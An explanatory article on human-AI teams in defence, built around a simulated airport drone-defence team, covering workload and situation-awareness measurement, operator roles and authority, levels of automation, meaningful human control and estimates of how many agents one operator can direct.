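# Human-AI teams in defence: what makes them difficult and how to study them in simulation

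## What a human-AI team is and why it is studied in simulation

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI agents that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Military documents usually call it a human-machine team. Armed forces are forming these teams because they are buying more uncrewed vehicles and cannot spare a person to steer each one. They are also unwilling to let software act alone where lives are at stake.

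In one such team, five drones and one person at a map screen defend the restricted zone of an airport. An intruding drone appears about a kilometre away. At the scenario's top speed of ten metres per second, it would reach the zone in roughly a hundred seconds, and a defending drone must come within ten metres to stop it. Software flies each defending drone. The person watches the map, and if a drone seems to be heading the wrong way, selects it with the mouse and clicks where it should go. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) built this simulation with advice from air defence specialists and describe it in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*. One reason they give for keeping a person in the team is that an AI system may flag fast movement at the perimeter at night as an intrusion, while someone who works at the airport would recognise the local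 police on their usual patrol.

An agent flies each drone. An agent is software that chooses its own actions within limits people set, and it sometimes controls a vehicle. The person at the screen is the operator, who directs, corrects or works beside the agents. A takeover is when the operator's click replaces the agent's own choice. Between takeovers, the operator does not steer. Engineers call this arrangement, in which the operator sets goals and steps in when needed, supervisory control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of the research with military teams in mind, divides the operator's job into determining the goals, monitoring whether operations are going as desired, diagnosing difficulties and intervening.

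### How a team differs from a person using a tool

A gun crew also depends on a machine, but few people would call the gun a teammate. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, attributes the difference to a feedback loop. An artillery crew knows what the gun can do and can largely predict the result, and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own that the crew must take into account. In a team, the operator's instructions limit what the drone may do, and what the drone does or reports changes the operator's next decision. This two-way influence is unusually strong in the airport team because no drone can perceive the other four. Only the operator sees the whole formation, but the operator needs the agents to fly five aircraft at once.

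The National Academies say that an AI system must have its own role and be able to work interdependently with the others to count as a team member. They add that calling the system a "teammate" does not imply that it is human-like, since a handler and a dog can make a good team, or that humans have less control over it. Who has authority over whom is decided separately, according to the mission.

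Other researchers define a team more strictly. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department's technology office, complain that military writers apply "team" to almost any pairing of a soldier with intelligent software. Their example is a drone operator whose camera feed runs through image-recognition software. This arrangement fits the British Ministry of Defence's description of human-machine teaming, but the software does not help divide up the work or share an understanding of the situation with the operator. The three researchers prefer a continuum from tool through collaboration to team. In early 2024 they placed the uncrewed aircraft that fly beside fighters well along this continuum, but short of full teaming.

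By their standard, the airport drones also fall short, because the agents cannot discuss a plan with the operator or propose a different division of tasks. But the dispute matters less for study design than it seems, because an operator who must anticipate software that makes its own choices has much the same problems whether or not the software counts as a teammate.

### Where the field comes from

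Research on human-AI teams has its oldest roots in the study of supervisory control. From the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others described how people oversee automatic machinery that does the moment-to-moment work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the phrase "ironies of automation" to describe how more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial, while making it less likely that the human has the practised skill it requires.

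Human-AI teaming has another root in military aviation, where crewed aircraft were paired with drones. In 2002 a NATO standard defined levels of control over a drone by data link, up to launching and recovering it. The idea of a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, dates from the same years. The US Air Force is now developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. The US Marine Corps chose Northrop Grumman and Kratos in January 2026 to develop its first CCA, and China paraded several designs of its own in September 2025.

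Research on teaming has not kept up with the development of the aircraft. The National Academies noted that studies of teamwork have mostly followed people who work together for hours, in one place and in fixed roles, whereas military teams may be spread out and stay together for weeks. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory, cites an earlier review of 76 experiments on people working with autonomous agents, most of them done in laboratories. The defence literature therefore contains far more claims about what teaming will deliver than measurements.

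### What makes these teams difficult

Attention is the most obvious limit. Each extra drone the operator has to watch adds to their workload, the mental and physical demand a task places on a person. In a simulation, for example, experienced air traffic controllers could report the presence of a smaller share of the aircraft as the number of aircraft grew.

Operators must also learn the interface and how the agents behave at the same time. About 80% of the participants in the airport study had no previous familiarity with drone control or defence, so the results of their first runs partly reflected learning to use the interface.

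Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People lose it when a machine does the work for them, which researchers call being "out of the loop". Someone who has only been monitoring is slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it. Better agents do not solve this problem. The National Academies quote the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be ready when they have to take over.

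A human-AI team needs calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is in the case at hand. Operators who trust the agents too little don't use them and so lose their benefit, as Rickli and colleagues put it, and operators who trust them too much rely on them in situations they cannot handle. In the harder scenario of the airport simulation, trained agents flying alone stopped the intruder in about 80% of runs, while people steering all five drones themselves stopped it in 64%. An operator who takes over every time will probably do worse than the agents alone, and one who never takes over adds nothing. To be useful, an operator has to recognise the roughly 20% of runs in which the agents would fail.

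Communication can fail even when every message is understandable. The National Academies describe a simulated three-member crew for a remotely piloted aircraft, with software as one member. The software could exchange messages with the two people in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on each target. Over time they adapted to the software's behaviour until coordination broke down across the whole crew.

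### Why simulation comes first

A live trial of the airport team would need six aircraft, closed airspace and a safety crew, and a wrong command could bring a drone down on someone. A simulated run costs almost nothing, so researchers can do many. Participants in the airport study completed 30 to 40 runs, each with one attempted intrusion, in a session of about 30 to 40 minutes.

Simulation also lets researchers stage the failures that matter most, which are rare. If an agent goes badly wrong once in 200 flights, researchers would need about 2,000 live flights to watch operators deal with ten such failures, and no two failures would be alike. In a simulator, they can schedule the same failure for every participant's twelfth run.

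Repetition also helps with ordinary runs. If two operators face the same intruder on the same path, a difference between their results comes from the operators and not the wind. Researchers can run the same operator through a scenario with and without the agents, which is a fair test of what the agents contribute. The simulator records exactly where everything was at each moment, so researchers can compare what an operator believed with what was true.

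A simulator cannot reproduce the knowledge that a mistake may kill somebody, or the faults and confusions of real equipment that nobody thought to program.

### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Recording whether a team stopped the intruder is easier than measuring the strain on the operator, and two operators with identical results may differ greatly in how close they were to losing control. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 chapter by Hart and Staveland behind the most widely used workload questionnaire, therefore defines workload as the burden a person bears to reach a particular level of performance. Workload in this sense depends on the operator's skill and circumstances as well as on the task, so Hart and Staveland chose to ask the operator. They started with ten candidate factors, collected ratings in 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft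 simulation, and kept six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

The mental demand item, as the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) reproduces it, asks "How much mental and perceptual activity was required", and gives thinking, deciding and looking among its examples. The person marks an answer on a line with 20 equal steps. In the original procedure each person also goes through the six scales in pairs and says which of the two contributes more to workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so a scale can win between zero and five times, and that count is its weight. With ratings $r_i$ and weights $w_i$, the overall score is

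$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\, r_i$$

Suppose an operator at the airport screen, using a scale from 1 to 21, gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 16 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 2 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 14 | 4 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 8 | 2 |
| Effort | 13 | 3 |
| Frustration | 9 | 1 |

The weighted score is 200 divided by 15, or 13.3. A plain average of the six ratings is 10.3, because it gives the easy mouse work the same weight as the thinking. Many researchers still skip the weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she left the choice to readers.

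A score of 13 means little by itself. Hart saw no prospect yet of a "redline", a point at which workload becomes too high whatever the task, and she warned that people rate a task partly against whatever they did just before it. It is safer to compare the same people doing the same job in two ways, and to look at the separate scales as well as the total. Islam and colleagues did this with 11 participants, who first steered all the drones and later only corrected trained agents. Scores improved on five of the six scales. The exception was physical demand, as expected when both jobs consist of clicking a mouse. Because everyone did the harder job first, some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than from the agents.

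### Measuring situation awareness with SAGAT

Asking people how aware they were of a situation works badly, since someone who missed an aircraft does not know there was anything to miss. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) instead tests what they know. The researcher freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays, asks questions about that moment and then resumes the run. The guide *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people questioned after the run would report what they remember and reconstruct, and that freezing at random moments keeps them from preparing.

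A typical question asks the operator to mark the position of every aircraft on an empty map. This tests perception, the first of three levels in Endsley's account of situation awareness. At the airport screen, a question testing comprehension, the second level, might ask which defender is best placed to intercept. A question testing projection, the third, might ask whether the intruder will reach the zone in the next thirty seconds if nobody acts. The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's record, and the score is the number or percentage correct. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants answered 38 questions over six freezes, turning away from the instruments to write. Each person's score was the number they got right.

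The method has also been used outside cockpits. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* used it with military staff in a command training exercise, where a short quiz appeared on their monitors twice a day. The quiz times were set in advance, which offers less protection than random freezes do.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that military testers have no agreed way of measuring situation awareness, even though it is a common requirement for the systems they test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) draws together 14 systematic reviews covering 38 tools. It finds the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and recommends it as current best practice, but also reports complaints about its usability. The freezes interrupt the task under study, and somebody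 has to write new questions for every scenario. SAGAT also requires pausing the situation, which is possible in a simulator but not with a drone in flight.

Researchers often use both instruments in one study, as the FAA, the US aviation regulator, did with air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. Neither can replace the other. Hart looked at studies that measured both workload and situation awareness and found that the two rose together in some, moved in opposite directions in others, and showed no relation in the rest.

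## Deciding what the people in the team will do

A workload score is specific to one job, so researchers have to define the job before they measure workload. The airport simulator allows several jobs, ranging from one where the drones fly themselves to one where a person directs all five. A result from one job is a poor guide to the others, even though the drones, the map and the intruder stay the same.

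### The roles a person can hold

Steering is the most direct role. The person flies one vehicle with a stick or keyboard and has little attention left for anything else. A lapse in attention affects the vehicle at once, and so does a delay on the data link, because the person is then reacting to a position the vehicle has already left. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes how delays of this kind led NASA to design its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without a human operator.

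A person who sets waypoints clicks the places a vehicle should pass through and leaves the flying to software. Participants in the airport study worked this way when they controlled all five drones themselves. They could queue any number of points for each drone and delete them. The person has to anticipate where the intruder will go, because the defenders have the same top speed as the intruder and a drone sent to its current position will trail behind it. The role fails when the person doesn't update the waypoints and a drone keeps flying towards a point that made sense twenty seconds ago.

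Operators can also assign targets or areas and let the agents work out the routes. For example, an operator might send one drone after the intruder and two others to cover the northern side. Operators no longer need to think about geometry, but they do need to keep track of which agent has which job. If they lose track, two drones can chase the same aircraft while part of the perimeter is unguarded.

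A set play is a procedure that the team has agreed in advance, with a part for every member, such as "form a line between the intruder and the zone". It lets the operator give several assignments with one command. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people delegate to automation, borrowed the idea from sports playbooks. The operator picks a play and fills in the details, such as which drones take part. This works only if the operator has learned what every play does and can recognise the situation it suits. Under time pressure, people may choose the closest match if no play fits.

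In the next role, the agent proposes and the person approves or rejects. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes an "approver" whom the agent contacts only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for an important action. The person has to work out the situation again at each request, often in seconds, and can easily start approving by reflex. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" and detecting risky actions that nobody thought to put on the approval list as open problems.

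The operator in the airport team mostly corrects the agents' mistakes. The agents act without asking, so the operator has to notice mistakes unprompted. Participants found this less work than controlling every drone, but it can go wrong in more ways. An operator can take over too late, take over from an agent that was right, or forget to hand the drone back. Feng and colleagues argue that people who share work with an agent in this way need controls for handing work back and forth, and a progress display that both the person and the agent use.

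Finally, a person can work beside the agents with a task of their own, as the pilot of a crewed fighter will with Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The pilot must divide their attention between flying and the agents, and either the pilot or the agents may leave a job undone because the other seemed to be doing it. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and colleagues (2025), four US Air Force officers, point out that cockpit displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, or tracks where nothing is flying. They think experienced pilots recognise unreliable information and know when they do not understand a situation and need to find out more. This is professional judgement, not an experimental result, and the four are sceptical of autonomous combat aircraft in general. But if they are right about pilots, a display that shows only the agents' conclusions removes the evidence a pilot would use to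 doubt them.

### Roles in a command post

Command and control is the work of deciding, ordering and monitoring what forces do, and the people who do it handle information more than vehicles. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect AI to create staff jobs that hardly exist now. For example, in a team that maintains the shared picture of a situation, some people would prepare the incoming data and others would check it for deception. They also draw three broad human roles from earlier studies: supervising, collaborating and overseeing.

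Madison and colleagues propose that headquarters keep a library of "team design patterns". A pattern breaks a task into steps and assigns each one to people or software, so that staff can reuse the pattern or switch to another. The proposal is a research agenda, but it rests partly on experiments. In one, Ramchurn and colleagues found that a team did best at scheduling when a person mediated between the software and the other people. This helped the team get around faulty predictions and unexpected events. Madison and colleagues leave open how roles should change as the software becomes more capable.

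### Writing down who decides

A role definition must specify who may decide what, when that authority passes to someone else and what happens if nobody answers. *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs*, by El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), describes how the platform underlying the airport simulator implements some of these rules in code. Several controllers can share one drone, and a command from a higher-priority controller overrides those from lower ones. The operator can take over from the agent because the operator has higher priority.

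Other decisions need more than a ranking. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to start it, break it into parts or change how the members work together. A member's authority can differ between tasks. For example, an airport agent may have the authority to choose a drone's course but not to launch the drone or change how the work is divided.

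The first row below describes the simulator. The other rows are examples of choices a study team would have to make. The duty officer is an invented addition.

| Decision | Who decides | When it passes to someone else | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of a drone | Agent | Operator sets a waypoint | Agent keeps control |
| Course of a redirected drone | Operator | Drone reaches its last waypoint | Agent resumes control |
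| Whether an aircraft is an intruder | Operator | Operator refers it to the duty officer | Drones follow it without stopping it |
| Stopping a confirmed intruder | Operator approves | Duty officer, after 15 seconds | Drones stop it |

The last column is easy to leave out, but it contains the hardest choices. If an operator takes thirty seconds to answer, the intruder comes 300 metres closer. When the operator is distracted and doesn't answer, treating silence as refusal lets an intruder in, while treating it as consent may lead the drones to stop a police aircraft. The table therefore treats silence differently in its last two rows, according to which mistake would be worse. The people accountable for the outcome should make that choice before the first run.

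### Levels of automation and their critics

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, so it does nothing if the person doesn't respond. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time.

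Later scales use the same idea, including the one for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues named their five levels after the user's role, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to rate the risk of a company's AI agents. An "operator" directs every action, a "collaborator" plans and works jointly with the agent, a "consultant" gives advice when asked, an "approver" gives permission in risky cases, and an "observer" can only monitor. The person in the airport team fits none of these roles well. The agents neither plan with the person nor ask for advice or permission, yet the person can do far more than watch.

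Critics think this sort of misfit is unavoidable. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department drop its debate over levels. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the work can be divided differently between person and computer in each. Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the advice, adding that it is not always clear which of two arrangements is "higher" and that levels give a designer little help in deciding what to build.

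They also argue that "autonomy" mixes two things: how much a machine can do without help (self-sufficiency) and how much people allow it to do without asking (self-directedness). Giving a capable machine too little freedom is under-reliance. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers managed closely because NASA did not fully trust the rovers' abilities. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle is over-trust. A single measure of autonomy cannot distinguish these two mistakes.

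Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* answers the complaint that a whole vehicle has a single level of automation. It sets a level separately for each function, such as guidance or object recognition, and lets that level change over time. This does not address the engineer David Kaber's objection, reported in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that predictions from such models may not match how operators of complex real systems behave. Levels are still a quick way to describe one function in one study, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how the team will perform.

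### Observing, predicting and directing each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from how team members depend on each other. A dependency is "hard" if the work cannot go ahead unless it is met, and "soft" if meeting it only offers a chance to do better. The airport agents have a hard dependency on the operator to recognise a police patrol, and a soft one when the operator sees a better angle of interception. Meeting one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way needs some means of telling the dog where to go.

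For every dependency, the designer checks three properties, which the survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) defines. Observability means each member can see what the other is doing and planning. Predictability comes from having a good enough model of the other to foresee its behaviour. Directability is the ability to influence the other, through anything from rare, coarse commands to continuous, fine control. The survey adds that nobody has established how much of each property a given task needs.

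On the airport screen, the operator can see where every drone is and how far its sensors reach, and can direct the drones with waypoints. Predicting what a drone will do next is harder. At each step an agent chooses only which way to turn, based on twelve numbers that describe where the intruder and the zone have recently been. It has no planned route that the screen could display, so the operator has to guess from the drone's path. A designer could run the agent forward a few seconds in the simulator and draw the result on the map, which would help the operator more than raising or lowering the level of automation. The agents also depend on the operator, but the design supports this even less, because the twelve numbers include nothing about the operator.

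Johnson and colleagues tried their method in a contest of simulated disaster-response robots with 26 teams from eight countries, and their institute's team came first. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much of the win was due to the design method and how much to the team's skill.

### Teammate or tool?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, traces the argument over what to call such agents to two computing pioneers in the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that makes decisions with a person, while Douglas Engelbart imagined a system that extends human intellect and stays under human control.

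People who prefer "teammate" say the word describes something real. *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaming from interaction by whether "near-peers" share goals, responsibilities and decision-making authority. If people train with an AI system as if it were equipment, they will not practise the mutual reliance and shared understanding the work needs. Supporters also compare AI systems to working dogs, as one contributor notes in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum.

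In SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should be exploiting what computers do differently. In the same article, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat robots as peers may become attached to them, expect them to bear responsibility and misjudge what they are for. Shneiderman is not arguing for less automation. His book extract in *Hitting the Books* points out that Neil Armstrong was in charge throughout the landing of the highly automated Lunar Module, which "was not his partner".

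Shneiderman also cites the Mars rovers as an excellent combination of remote human control and automation. Bradshaw and colleagues used the early rovers as an example of people holding a machine back. Both readings can be true, because keeping people firmly in charge may well mean that the machine does less than it could.

Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the dispute over the word "teammate" "quite sterile" and suggest "sidekick" instead. But the label can have practical effects. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) found the teammate idea useful for brainstorming but uncomfortable where someone had to answer for a decision. "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore," one said.

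People who see agents as teammates and people who see them as tools would both want the airport operator to be able to see, predict and direct the drones. They would disagree about whether an agent should propose a different division of work, as a teammate might. Study teams can test agents that do this and agents that don't, but they should give every participant the same description of the agents. Calling the drones "teammates" in one group's briefing and "the system" in another's could by itself change how much people rely on them.

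### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate over autonomous weapons in the 2010s as a demand that people be more than nominally present. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or holding back, and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. Madison and colleagues state the practical requirement more simply, saying that people must be able to make informed and timely decisions that bring about or prevent an outcome.

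An operator can formally have full authority and still fail both parts of that requirement, and one reason is lack of time. Suppose a defending drone has drifted 200 metres from where it should be. At ten metres per second, it needs twenty seconds to get back, so in a run of a hundred seconds the operator's last useful command comes at about second 80. If the drone's error becomes visible only at second 65, the operator has fifteen seconds to notice it, understand it, select the drone and click. The operator still has the authority to send a command at second 85, but the drone will not get back before the run ends.

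Knowledge is the other reason. The simulated radar has a 5% chance of missing the intruder in any second, and the positions on the map contain errors. The operator therefore judges the agents from a picture that may itself be wrong. El Moujtahid and colleagues criticise the original idea of meaningful human control on the ground that people may lack the expertise to control an AI system effectively. They turn to four further properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues:

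- Designers state the situations in which the system may act, with moral as well as technical limits.
- People and agents work from compatible pictures of the situation.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Every action of the AI system links to people who know that they are responsible for it.

The third property is the easiest to check against a role table. If a row makes the operator responsible for stopping an intruder, but the evidence arrives after the operator's last chance to give a useful command, the row is wrong and the study should not use it.

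### Software that decides who is in control

Some researchers let software move control between the person and the agent during the task. Johnson and colleagues, who worked on such methods for years under names like "adjustable autonomy", found that the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when. Moving a task also creates new coordination work, which changes the person's remaining job.

One recent approach adds a "manager" program that learns by trial and error. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) tested it in simulated driving, with a team that represented a human driver and an automated one. The manager steps in only when the team breaks a rule, for example by getting too close to another car. It then decides who drives next, and may keep the same driver. When one driver was clearly better, the manager learned to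 recognise this. The gains came when the drivers were more evenly matched and conditions were mixed, with some teams scoring about 187% of what their best member scored driving alone.

Fuchs and colleagues then checked how close a manager comes to the best possible choices, using small grid worlds where they could calculate the answer. The members, all software, differed in how near they were willing to go to a cell that ended the run in failure. In this second paper, *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), the manager's reward at the end of a run is

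$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(\nu\rho) & \text{if the team reaches its goal} \\ -\tanh(\nu\rho) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of times the manager had to step in and $\nu$ sets how much each time costs. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1, so a success always earns more than a failure, and a success with few interventions earns the most. With $\nu = 0.1$, a successful run earns 0.80 after two interventions and 0.24 after ten. In most tests the manager's choices were perfect or nearly so.

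People are harder to manage than the software drivers in a grid world because a person who has been out of the loop can't take over instantly. If the manager program waits until a rule is broken, it hands over control when the person has the least time to respond. In the airport team, a rule that triggers when the intruder is 400 metres from the zone would leave the operator forty seconds, and one that triggers at 100 metres would leave ten. The people who run the study have to choose this distance and enter it in the role table, where they also list the manager program as a member that holds authority.

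## Estimating how many agents one person can direct

Once the study team has listed in the role table what the operator does for each agent, it has to decide how many agents to simulate. Engineers call the number of agents one operator can direct the fan-out. Most armed forces start with a low fan-out. US civil rules forbid one person to control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that military drones also needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations. A human-AI team should let each operator direct more agents.

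### The basic estimate

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without help before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to put it right. The 120 seconds are the drone's neglect time and the 20 seconds are its interaction time. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time for six interactions of 20 seconds, and so for six other drones. Counting the original drone, that makes seven:

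$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{120}{20} + 1 = 7$$

Olsen and Goodrich, of Brigham Young University, derived the formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. In the example, each drone needs the operator for 20 seconds out of every 140, or a seventh of the operator's time, so seven drones use all of it.

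Neglect time is defined as ending when the robot's effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum, which somebody has to choose. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured how well robots perform when neglected. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and arithmetic problems kept them away from the robots for set periods. After 30 seconds alone, a robot with a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had fallen to zero or close to it. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the study also reports the minimum performance it assumes.

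Crandall and colleagues define interaction time as the time a person is expected to need to bring a robot back to peak performance. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. Most of this happens in the operator's head, so a researcher who times only mouse activity will underestimate interaction time and overestimate fan-out.

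The "plus one" is also correct only if the robot keeps making progress while the operator deals with it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* leaves it out and divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, until it stops or gets a new one. If the drone in the example keeps flying usefully during the interaction, its activity time is 140 seconds and the answer is still seven. If it hovers and waits, its activity time is 120 seconds and the answer is six.

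Olsen and Wood changed the measure because their first one gave times much longer than people actually left robots alone. They had put a robot at a random place in a maze, given it a goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. In practice, users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, or gave them only short errands because they did not trust them with longer ones. Micromanaging an agent shortens its neglect time, however capable the agent is.

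### Adding waiting time

The basic formula leaves out the time an agent spends needing help and not getting it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two kinds of waiting. An agent may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. Their revised formula adds both to the interaction time:

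$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds per interaction, the fan-out is 120 divided by 40, plus one, which is four. A delay that seems short therefore reduces the number of drones one person can direct from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction. Even this limit is rough, because the formula counts some of the operator's work twice, once as interaction with one drone and again as waiting time for the drones queued behind it. The researcher also has to supply the waiting time in advance, although it depends on the number of drones, which the formula is supposed to find.

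### Why the basic formula overestimates

In the example, one operator could direct seven drones only if each drone needed help just as the operator finished with the previous one. In practice, drones often need help at the same time. When an intruder changes course, several defending drones may be out of position at once.

Switching between drones also takes time, because the operator has to recall what the next one was doing and why. Olsen and Goodrich thought this probably contributed most to an upper bound on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. Crandall and colleagues describe how a robot's performance can keep falling for a while after the operator turns to it. Switching time is hard to measure separately. Cummings and Mitchell could log which drone a person had selected, but not when the person understood its situation.

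The formula uses averages, so it can miss the busy periods when operators fail. A run in the airport simulation lasts about 100 seconds, and the drones may need no attention for the first 40. If four of them then need 20 seconds each, the operator finishes at second 120, after the run is over. Averaged over an hour of such runs and the pauses between them, the operator's workload would still seem to leave plenty of spare time.

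The formula also requires identical agents with independent jobs. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the rest. For example, an operator might direct four drones that each need 20 seconds of attention, then add a fifth agent that can work alone for only 30 seconds. Attending to the four drones takes 80 seconds, so the operator can't return to the fifth agent in time, and the team is unworkable even though the drones alone were well within the limit.

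### A simple queue simulation

A short program can simulate what happens when several agents need help at once. It gives every agent a random time until it next needs help, averaging 120 seconds. When that time runs out, the agent joins a queue. The simulated operator takes the agent that has waited longest, spends a random time on it, averaging 20 seconds, and sends it back to work. The program records every wait and the fraction of time the operator was busy.

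If both times follow an exponential distribution, in which most intervals are short and a few are very long, the long-run results also have an exact solution. Engineers know it as the machine-repair problem, after a mechanic who looks after several machines. For the example it gives these figures:

| Agents | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 6 seconds | 2% |
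| 4 | 53% | 11 seconds | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds | 7% |
| 6 | 74% | 23 seconds | 12% |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds | 19% |

With seven agents, almost one request in five waits more than a minute, long enough for an intruder at the airport to cover 600 metres, even though the operator is idle for nearly a fifth of the session. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in this example can direct at most five agents.

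The program calculates the waiting time, so nobody has to guess it. It also makes other assumptions easy to try. Adding ten seconds to each interaction to account for switching between agents raises the busy time with five agents from 64% to 80%, and the average wait from 16 to 37 seconds. Giving each type of agent its own times would cover mixed teams such as the one in Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, where one operator supervises air, surface and underwater vehicles.

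The simulated operator is still better than a real one in one respect, because it never overlooks an agent. A study team can correct this by adding a random delay before the operator notices some agents, but the length of that delay has to come from experiments with people.

### Laboratory experiments

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people far more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. Participants searched simulated mazes for ten targets with 18 robots. Some paid volunteers made little effort in early sessions, so the researchers had groups of eight race for cash prizes, and fan-out rose. They tested three kinds of robot with the same controls and varied the share of the maze that obstacles filled. In one competition, they also used a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll.

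| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Similar people could keep between one and nine robots going, depending on the robots' software, the difficulty of the maze and the size of the display. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. An estimate made with slow quadcopters is therefore a poor guide to how many jets one person can direct.

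Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on one kind of robot could predict how a team would do. They used neglect and interaction times from 13 people to predict how quickly one person with three robots would find nine goals. A second group of 24 people then did the task. The predictions closely matched the results in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams that relied on the simpler robots finished much faster than predicted. This was because people stationed robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no goal nearby, so the robots' jobs were no longer independent.

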